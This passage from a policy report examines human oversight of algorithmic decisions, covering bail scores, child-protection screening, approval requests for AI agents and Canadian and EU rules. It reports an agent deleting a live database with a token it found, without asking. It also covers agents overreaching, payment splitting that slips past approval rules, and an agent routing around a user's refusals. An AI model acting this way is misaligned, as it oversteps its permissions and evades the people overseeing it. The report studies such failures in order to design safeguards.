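The two studies made different comparisons, so these results need not contradict those of Angelova and colleagues. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would offend if released. The program recommends detaining 40 people, of whom 13 would offend, so it makes 34 mistakes: 27 unnecessary detentions and seven offenders released. A judge detains 25 people, of whom eight would offend, and makes 29 mistakes (17 + 12), fewer than the program. But if the program also recommended detaining only 25 people, and ten of them would offend, it would make 25 mistakes (15 + 10). The judge can be worse than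 the program at ranking defendants and still be right to reject a cut-off that is too harsh.

In Utah, where judges were harsher than the program, the score led them to release more people without cash bail. Imai and colleagues find that the decisions made with the score look better the more harm one attributes to cash bail. For some combinations of values, the data don't settle whether the score improved the decisions.

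A trial's design may also affect its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges whose response to the score depends on how researchers run the experiment. If real judges behave this way, the effect measured in a trial may differ from the effect when every case comes with a score.

### How hotline screeners handled wrong scores

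In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners on a child-protection hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on records of earlier child-protection contact, welfare benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model predicts whether the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another whether someone will report the child again. The tool converts each prediction to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score for any child in the report.

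If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the program labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". The screener can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

After the launch, staff found that a technical fault had made the program miscalculate some inputs, often recording a zero instead of a higher number. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Their analysis covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that began before the tool launched. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

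The tool changed which families the county investigated. Screeners investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners were more likely to depart from the program when its score was wrong. They overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of those shown in error. Among reports that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest.

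Investigators then opened a new case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that score range. This suggests that the screeners had picked the right reports. But the decision to open a case is only another official's judgement, and nobody investigated the families whom screeners turned away.

The screeners could make up for the fault without discovering it, because they had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were often correct when the program's inputs were wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well. Most of the scores were close to correct, so the study provides less evidence about how screeners would cope with a more serious failure.

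The protection was also incomplete, because screeners still investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken mandatory label. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations, but the label probably prompted others. When scores were not among the highest, screeners showed little sign of correcting those that were too high.

### Accuracy and racial disparities in child protection

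Later evidence on the Allegheny tool's accuracy is mixed. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) summarises an evaluation that found a slight fall in the number of children whom screeners correctly left uninvestigated, which disappointed supporters who had hoped for a larger gain in accuracy. The evaluation also found no large or consistent differences in outcomes between racial groups, so it did not confirm critics' fears that the tool would widen racial disparities in investigations.

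GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the screeners' decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's decisions alone would have been. By contrast, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) reports that the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations, newly opened cases and removals from home.

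Both findings can be true, because GroupLens compares screeners who had the tool against the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them against screeners without it. Screeners and the tool together may have treated black and white families more equally than either would have alone. Two of the three researchers behind the second finding had earlier done a study to validate the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful.

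*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, gives stronger evidence that such a tool can help. It compared child-protection workers who had access to an algorithm with workers who did not. Access helped workers protect children from the most severe 1% of harm, a category that includes over half of the children with maltreatment confirmed by a hospital. Access did not increase disparities between groups of children and may have reduced them. The experiment supports giving workers the information, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their overrides.

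### Swiss caseworkers who left the reports unread

A 2005 experiment in 21 Swiss employment offices tested software that predicted which training or work programme would help each jobseeker most. Following the software was optional and took extra effort. J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland* describes the experiment, which covered 35,390 jobseekers.

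About half of the caseworkers, chosen at random, received an hour of training and access to the software. For each client they could download a report that estimated how many months of stable work would follow each programme and sorted the programmes into best, intermediate and worst. The researchers encouraged caseworkers to pick from the best group but left the choice to them. Jobseekers had less freedom, because their benefits could be suspended if they refused the assigned programme.

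Access to the software made no difference to the caseworkers' choices. In both groups, 29% of jobseekers went to a programme in the best category, and only 12% went to the one the software ranked first. For nearly two-thirds of the jobseekers whose caseworkers had access, the caseworker never looked at the report.

Those caseworkers did not weigh the advice and reject it, so their choices are weak evidence about the quality of human judgement. The experiment also cannot show whether the software's advice was good, because too few caseworkers followed it for the researchers to compare how many of their clients found work. The researchers suggest that caseworkers trusted themselves more than the software, or feared that following it would later reduce their independence.

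Polish clerks, by contrast, rarely changed the profile that their program had assigned. They had to justify any change, whereas the Swiss software did nothing until a caseworker opened a report. The countries and tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that override rates can depend heavily on which choice takes less work.

### Why some officials correct a program and others do not

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people can't reliably do what such policies ask of them. That conclusion fits most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but not the best 10% or, for the most part, the Allegheny screeners. Part of the explanation is that people can have information the program lacks. For example, a screener who hears a frightened caller describe an injury learns something that old records can't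 contain.

Extra information doesn't help every judge, however. The skilled and unskilled judges received the same kind of report, including the details that the program ignored. The skilled judges picked out the details that mattered, while the others gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will return to court.

Feedback could teach officials which details matter, but they get it for only some of their decisions. A judge may learn that a released defendant committed a crime, but can't learn whether a detained defendant would have. Lenders likewise can't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. A screener can learn what an investigation found, but may hear nothing about a family that wasn't investigated unless someone reports it again. As a result, judges can keep detaining people unnecessarily for years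 without learning of the mistake, and screeners can keep passing over families who should have been investigated.

Having to justify an override makes officials follow a program more often, though not always. Allegheny's screeners overrode a third of the mandatory labels even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. Their supervisors evidently gave it often, while Polish clerks feared repercussions. Requiring approval may therefore limit overrides in one office and nearly prevent them in another.

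Officials may also fear blame for one kind of error more than the other. The public can easily connect a judge with a violent crime by someone the judge released, but few people hear of an unnecessary detention. A judge who detains someone against advice to release risks much less blame, since nobody will see what the defendant would have done. Advice to release shifts some of the blame for a crime to whoever designed the program, which would explain why it changed decisions in Kentucky even when the score gave judges no new information. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, similarly suggests that scores may lend legitimacy to officials who make high-stakes decisions.

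Fear of blame may also explain why Allegheny's screeners corrected low scores more readily than high ones, since a child's death after an ignored call is the mistake they have most reason to dread. But the evidence is inconclusive, because the fault often erased warning signs that the screeners could still find in the records, and noticing a warning sign is easier than noticing that a high score lacks one.

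These influences help explain why the frequency of overrides is a poor guide to their quality. Allegheny's screeners rejected mandatory labels at a higher rate than the mid-Atlantic judges rejected recommendations overall, yet the screeners' overrides look better. An agency that wants to know whether its staff improve on a program has to compare outcomes, or at least check whether staff override the program more often when it is wrong.

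### What officials can undo after a wrong decision

| Mistake | What officials can do later | What they can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary detention | Release the defendant at a later hearing | Time in jail, and possibly a job or a fair chance at trial |
| Release of someone who then commits a crime | Detain the defendant | What the victim lost |
| Unnecessary separation of a family | Return the child | The time apart, and the child's sense of security |
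| Missed warning of abuse | Investigate if someone reports the child again | The child's health or life |

A bail decision is formally easy to reverse, because another judge can change it at the next hearing. But Albright notes that detention before trial affects later outcomes, including the likelihood of a conviction. A few weeks in jail can therefore influence whether a defendant receives a much longer sentence. Defendants also have little chance to prevent a mistaken decision. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided before the bail hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

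Releasing the wrong person is also reversible in principle, since police can arrest the defendant again. If the defendant only missed a court date, a new arrest may repair most of the damage, but it can't undo a serious assault. Most released defendants commit no such crime, though, so detaining many people to prevent one assault also causes irreversible harm.

A wrong score on the child-protection hotline can lead a screener to start an investigation, but not to remove a child. A social worker then visits and decides whether to open a case, so officials have more chances to notice the mistake before a family is separated. The investigation can still be intrusive and frightening, and closing it doesn't erase the family's history. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) quotes an audit's criticism that some of the tool's predictors "offer no means of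 recourse for families marked by these indicators". Such a family may get a high score again the next time someone calls about them.

If a screener wrongly closes a report, no social worker visits, and the mistake may not be caught unless someone calls again. Allegheny's rules partly account for this, because a screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with one of the highest scores but not to investigate a family with a low score. This guards against the mistake that is hardest to undo, but it also means more investigations of families who did nothing wrong.

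## AI agents that ask a person before acting

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as an email account, a payment service or a computer's file system. Many agents ask the user before they act. The request is a recommendation, because the user can refuse it and lose only some time. A user who wrongly approves a request may lose their own money or files, whereas a judge who wrongly detains someone harms the defendant.

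When an AI agent asks its operator before acting, the operator is often also the person affected. A law professor asked an agent to renumber pages and lost a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. But agents also pay other people, write to them and store data about them, and these people never see the agent's request for approval.

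### One task with three kinds of step

Leila, a fictional wedding photographer, asks an agent to finish the paperwork for a job. The agent has to write to the couple about their invoice, pay her assistant €600 and free up space on her full disk.

The agent first drafts the email, so Leila can correct a wrong amount before anyone else sees it. Sending the email is a separate step, because a later correction wouldn't make the couple forget the mistake.

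Next the agent proposes the payment, but to the wrong assistant, who has the same first name as the right one. If Leila approves, the right assistant goes unpaid, and getting the money back depends on Leila's bank and on the recipient, who may have spent it.

Finally, the agent proposes to delete a folder that it has wrongly classified as duplicates. The folder holds the only copies of the wedding photos, so if Leila approves a permanent deletion, she probably can't get them back. The couple would lose more than she would, and her approval binds them.

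| Step | If it is wrong | What would make it safer |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | Leila edits it | Little, since she reads it before sending |
| Send the email | She sends a correction | A short delay during which she can cancel |
| Pay €600 | Recovery depends on the bank and the recipient | A spending limit and a check of the payee's name |
| Delete the only copy | The photos are gone | A trash folder that keeps files for 30 days |

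### Matching approval to the action

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple approval gate that blocks actions a rule forbids, runs those a rule allows, and asks a person about the rest. Its designers sort actions by how easy they are to undo and how much damage they could do.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a finer scheme for software security that also suits Leila's task. Its criteria are the harm from a mistake, whether and how fast someone can undo it, the time available, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information the agent relies on.

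| Most freedom the agent should have | Main conditions | Example from Leila's task |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Quick automatic undo, little harm, a good independent check and little risk of manipulation | Save a draft |
| Act within limits set in advance, while a person can stop it | All but one of the conditions above, or an action that is easy to undo or check but too urgent for review | Move files to a trash folder |
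| Ask each time | Serious harm or difficult undo, with enough time for review | Pay the assistant, or delete the only copy |
| Only advise | No good check, combined with serious harm or a risk of manipulation | Judge whether an odd email about new bank details is genuine |

Ghanem compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review. If there is too little, asking for approval is pointless, and the choice is between setting limits in advance and not letting the agent act at all. None of Leila's steps is that urgent.

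Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion. This makes the scheme hard to automate, because the harm a deletion command does depends on whether a backup exists. Even a tool's basic effect may not be clear from its name. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a language model that sorted tools by consequence, based on their descriptions. When Yan simulated rules that banned a whole category, such as deletion, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and mistakenly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of banned tools missed to 11% but raised the share of other tools stopped to 7%.

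In Ghanem's scheme, whoever is accountable for the system defines "low" and "high" harm. Ghanem presents the scheme's central claims as hypotheses to test.

### How often people approve requests

Users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with drug alerts, that rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are for harmless commands.

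Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one of the agent's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic sells as "auto mode", blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

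The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own work. The test also came from a company with a reason to promote its automated check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes stayed the same throughout.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

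In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of such actions, but about a third of these participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

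Yan's 59.6% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, because Yan's participants saw a few plain-language requests in a session of about 11 minutes, while Anthropic's testers saw many technical ones. Some of what Yan counted as overreach may also have been welcome, since 88% of the participants who were asked about every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, though the study can't isolate the cause. Yan also recruited some participants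 only for this group, so assignment was not fully random.

Fewer requests therefore don't guarantee better answers. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly finds in simulations that cutting requests helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how good the selection must be. Suppose a tired user catches 5% of dangerous actions when asked about everything, and a fresh user catches 17% when asked about only a few. The shorter list catches more if it includes more than about 29% of the dangerous actions (5 divided by 17). Even a perfect selection would leave 83% of them uncaught, so other safeguards must limit the damage.

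### What a request should show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Summaries of the whole plan and before-and-after views of a file tell the user more. A command can be worded so that the user can't see any of its effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

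Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests people think harder about a plan. It doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since they may reject a plan just because they dislike its approach.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it. Leila would probably stop if she read "permanently delete 1,240 photos, no other copy found", but might approve a line that gave only the folder's name. They also want users to be able to refuse a whole approach. After one interviewee refused several commands, the agent stopped asking and found another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it complied with the refusals. These recommendations come from interviews and a survey, so their effect on users' decisions still needs testing.

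In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest grouping related actions for review, asking users for their own view before showing the agent's, and planting known errors to find out who has stopped reading. They also recommend enforced breaks. An employer can schedule these, but someone like Leila, who has no supervisor, would need her software to do it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

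### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) hit a problem with login credentials while working in the company's test environment. The company's founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the command to Railway, the cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database, along with the backups attached to the volume.

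The agent did not ask anyone first, although its instructions warned against destructive commands the user had not requested. Railway's API did not require confirmation either.

A request for approval might not have prevented the accident. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and the agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A person who trusted that assumption could easily have approved it. Crane wants such systems to make a person type the volume's name, which would help if the name showed that the data was live.

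Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the missing data. It later recovered the full database, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written before the recovery that three months of bookings were gone, which proved too pessimistic.

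Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. People who deleted a volume on Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but its API deleted volumes immediately. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for deletions through the API.

The recovery restored the data, but too late for the rental firms that had customers at the counter that Saturday and no record of their bookings. Those firms had not chosen the agent and could not have refused its action.

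### The case for fewer requests

An undo period works even if the user approves a mistake, as long as someone notices in time. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. In 83% of the reports that showed whether the user had noticed the harm, the user had noticed immediately. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss. People are more likely to post about severe losses they have noticed, so these percentages don't describe agents' mistakes in general. They do suggest that a short undo period would have saved many of these users' files.

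Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command so the agent can inspect changes and undo them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes remained on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed less input from the user.

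A single review at the end replaces many small decisions, but a tired user may still skim it. If Leila accepts all the changes at once, she loses the photos. A trash folder that keeps them for another 30 days would protect her from that mistake too.

Payments need limits because the agent can't stop them once the money has left. A limit on each payment isn't enough. If Leila lets the agent make payments under €50 without asking, 20 payments of €40 would cost her €800. A daily limit of €100 would stop the third payment. In the tests in *Approve What, Exactly?*, splitting a payment always got round the approval rule when there was no limit on the total, and never did when there was one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

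Users who get too many approval requests often turn them off entirely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two earlier ways to avoid constant approvals: a sandbox, which isolates the agent but takes effort to configure, and a setting that turns off all requests. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with requests turned off. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode, which replaces manual approval with an automated check, the default on several plans. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

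### The case for keeping explicit approval

Undoing an agent's actions can't take back a password that an attacker already has, so YoloFS still asks a person before an agent reads sensitive files, even though it lets the agent edit other files freely. Sent messages and payments to strangers can't be taken back this way either.

Some questions also depend on what the user wants. For example, it is up to the user whether an agent may read their private messages to plan a trip, and a model can only predict their answer. For a third group in Yan's study, an automated reviewer could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, and it referred all seven overreach actions.

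Automated checks may also miss more of an agent's own mistakes than tests suggest. Ghanem points out that two models with similar training can share blind spots. He proposes measuring this by dividing a check's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the agent and the check fail independently. Anthropic's check missed 11% of planted commands. If it missed 33% of the dangerous commands Claude proposed, the ratio would be 3, but the real ratio is unknown. The data from flagged sessions are somewhat reassuring because they cover real work.

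Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automated check for all his own coding but switches back to manual review when the agent comments on other teams' work, presumably because his colleagues would bear the consequences of a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who stop doing a task lose the skill to supervise it. Their critics reply that users will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent acts. That difference is real, but it supports having agents ask before consequential actions more than having them ask before every command.

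If deleted files went to a trash folder and the agent's spending limit were below €600, the agent would ask Leila before sending the email, paying the assistant and emptying the trash. She is the right person to answer the first two requests, but she should check with the couple that they have their photos before she answers the third.

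## Laws that set the level of oversight by reversibility

The company that built Leila's agent could choose whether the agent asked her before deleting a folder. Governments require human involvement in some decisions, and the rules sometimes depend on whether a wrong decision could be undone. Canada includes reversibility in its scoring system for government software. The EU considers it when deciding which AI systems to regulate strictly. UK and US rules rely more on people asking for a review after the decision.

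### Canada's four levels

Canadian federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* when software makes or supports a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive is a binding government policy, not an act of Parliament. Each system gets one of four impact levels.

| Level | Effect on people | Usual reversibility and duration | Who may decide |
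|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human must make the final decision |

A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

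The table follows the April 2023 version of the directive. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, mainly to improve transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the line between Levels II and III. It added requirements that staff at the lower levels take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system, and that staff at the higher levels review each output for accuracy and appropriateness. The draft would also have made departments record overrides and use them to find faults.

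According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies both when software decides alone and when an officer makes the final decision with the help of a score, recommendation or summary. A Canadian version of the Home Office's asylum summaries would therefore need an assessment.

The guide exempts software that only automates calculations or applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age. The directive should apply to a program like Robodebt, because dividing a year's income by 26 replaced an officer's judgement about what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. A department might still try to claim the exemption, since the division is a calculation.

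### How many points reversibility carries

A department finds its system's level by completing a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, sets out the scoring. The 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points in total. A system that scores up to 25% of that maximum is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III and anything higher is Level IV.

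One question asks whether the decision's effects are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. In two published assessments, "reversible" earned one point. On a separate question about duration, brief effects earned one point and effects lasting months earned two, so the four answers on reversibility probably earn one to four points. If so, changing "reversible" to "irreversible" adds three points, which is less than 2% of the maximum and small compared with the roughly 42 points that each level spans.

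Other answers add more points than the answer about reversibility. In both assessments, using personal information, combining data from several sources and connecting to other computer systems each added four points. The current tool gives up to 55 points for questions about data and up to 52 for all the questions about impact, including reversibility. The World Privacy Forum (2024) explains that the Treasury Board sets each question's points by its importance relative to the others.

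In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, Employment and Social Development Canada scored a program for unemployment benefits at 30 points, 18 of which came from questions about data. If the program's effects were irreversible and perpetual, its score would rise to 36, which is 21% of the current maximum and still Level I. If the department also gave the worst answers on rights, equality, health and economic interests, the score would reach 48, or 28% of the maximum, which is Level II, where software may decide alone.

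The current questionnaire asks more about harm than the one the department completed, so a new assessment of such a program would probably score higher. But the calculation shows that the score can contradict the directive's description of the levels. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide said that reversibility and duration distinguished the levels. The current edition describes the scoring more accurately by listing them alongside the system's context and the risks of its data.

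### A deduction that removes the human decision

The tool also includes 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a system has a risk score of 90 out of 169, or 53%. This puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If its safeguards score 62 out of 77, just over 80%, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%. The system is then at Level II and may decide alone, assuming the final 2025 text kept the draft's line between the levels. If its safeguards scored 61, it would get no deduction, and a human would still have to make the final decision.

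The same thing can happen to any system with a risk score between 87 and 99. For scores between 129 and 149, the deduction lowers the system from Level IV to Level III, so a human must still decide but the Treasury Board no longer has to approve the system.

One argument for the deduction is that it gives departments a reason to test for bias, keep records of each decision and set up a way to challenge it, all of which make mistakes easier to find. Another is that human decisions can also be wrong, as the bail judges' overrides showed.

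Most safeguards make a mistake less likely or easier to trace, without making its effects easier to undo. In the version the employment department completed, removing identifying details from the data and logging overrides each earned one point, and letting staff override the system earned two. A department could therefore use the points for allowing overrides to help it avoid the rule that a human must decide. A simple correction would be to withhold the deduction from any system whose effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.

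The deduction may be rare in practice. The employment department's system earned 29 points for its safeguards and an immigration system earned 35, and neither qualified for the deduction.

### What departments wrote about their own systems

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) published that second assessment for two tools that process work permits for people already in Canada. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), the tools use rules written by staff to identify routine applications and approve their eligibility. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible, for example on security grounds, and makes the final decision. The tools cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

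IRCC scored the tools at 52 points, or Level II. It answered that the stakes were "very high" but the effects were reversible, because people can apply again within 90 days of a refusal or ask the Federal Court to review it. These options mainly provide formal reversibility. A refused applicant whose old permit has expired generally has to stop working, and a later approval doesn't repay the lost wages.

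IRCC's better argument is that refusals come from officers, so the tools cause no harm. This is mostly true when the tools approve applications, but they also sort the remaining applications into groups by complexity, and officers see the groups in a spreadsheet. IRCC trains officers to ignore the groups and tells them in the user manual that the groups do not indicate risk. It also checks whether officers would have approved the same applications as the tools. That check can find mistaken approvals, but as described it can't show whether the sorting influenced decisions on the other applications.

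Sorting can also make people wait longer. IRCC released an assessment of a similar model for study-permit extensions on 12 November 2025, according to the Open Government Portal. Immigration News Canada reported that extensions were taking 162 days on average and that the model was meant to approve routine eligibility instantly. If the model wrongly treats a simple application as complex, the student may wait much longer even though nobody has refused the application. But automatic approvals free officers to work on the remaining applications, so students in the slower group may still wait less than before.

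In the work-permit case, the directive would have allowed fully automated decisions, but IRCC chose to keep an officer involved. Its assessment is therefore not evidence that the level ensured human involvement.

The unemployment-benefit program is a harder case, although it scored lower. Officers recalculate a claim when new information arrives, and about 300,000 of these cases come in each year. The program predicts whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so the department can close the cases in the last group without further work. The department rated the program Level I, judging its effects to be reversible and brief.

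It reports that the program identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, and that the worst mistake is closing the file of someone who was owed more. An officer will recalculate a closed claim if the claimant asks, and staff also check some closed claims at random. But the 2023 rules required no notice for Level I systems, so an underpaid claimant may have no reason to ask, and a mistake that is easy to correct may never be corrected. The 2024 draft proposed notice at every level, which would help, but claimants would not learn from a general notice that the program had closed their file.

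### Reversibility in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses rather than scoring individual systems. The list includes many of the uses in this report, such as deciding on welfare benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and helping authorities examine asylum and visa applications. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses in the listed fields, and reversibility is one of the criteria it must consider.

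Article 7 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed, given the technical means available. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. A Canadian department can describe a refusal as reversible because the person may apply again. But under Article 7, the Commission could not treat a refusal that harmed someone's fundamental rights as easily reversible, even if a court later cancelled it.

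The Commission must also consider whether a person could override the system before it caused harm, and whether the people affected depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out of it.

Article 7 affects only which uses are added to the list. For listed uses, Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. EDPS (2026) similarly advises EU institutions to use more formal and fail-safe oversight for riskier processing and lighter checks elsewhere. Neither Article 14 nor the EDPS advice sets a level at which a human must personally make the final decision.

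Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The organisation using it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover much of what makes human involvement meaningful, but they do not explicitly include giving overseers enough time.

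Reversing an output may not undo its effects. An officer who cancels a false risk rating has complied with Article 14, even if the rating has already caused a couple to miss their wedding date. The article gives the operator the power to reverse an output, but gives the affected person no right to make the operator use it.

The article's strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second confirmation if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match may lead to an arrest or a deportation.

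The Act also exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, as long as they do not profile people. A developer might try to use this exemption for a program that summarises asylum interviews, even though a faulty summary could determine the outcome of a claim like Samira's.

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. On 16 June, Parliament approved an amending regulation that postpones them to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). The rules for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay wanted technical standards to be ready first. For the people affected, the delay means that Article 14 will give operators no enforceable power to reject an output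 for at least another year, and nobody will be able to measure whether that power helps during that time.

### Article 22 and the proposal to loosen it

Until then, the EU's main protection is Article 22 of the GDPR, the limit on solely automated decisions that the SCHUFA ruling applied to credit scores. The article applies regardless of whether a decision can be reversed, so a refused phone contract and a cancelled welfare benefit can both fall under it if the effect is significant enough.

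Regulators can impose large fines for automated decisions made without real human intervention. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million against Uber, according to the compliance software company Dastra. The authority found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without any real human intervention. Even if a review restores a driver's account, the driver has still lost the fares from the time it was deactivated.

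The European Commission's *Règlement omnibus numérique*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. At present a company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, which can be hard to argue when an employee could make the decision instead. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even then. The people affected would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. A bank with enough staff to examine every loan application could therefore let software refuse applications and have staff review only the refusals that applicants contest.

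The member states removed this change from their first compromise draft. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026), they were discussing a second compromise text in April 2026. The existing article stays in force unless the Council and Parliament agree on a replacement.

### What the UK changed in 2025

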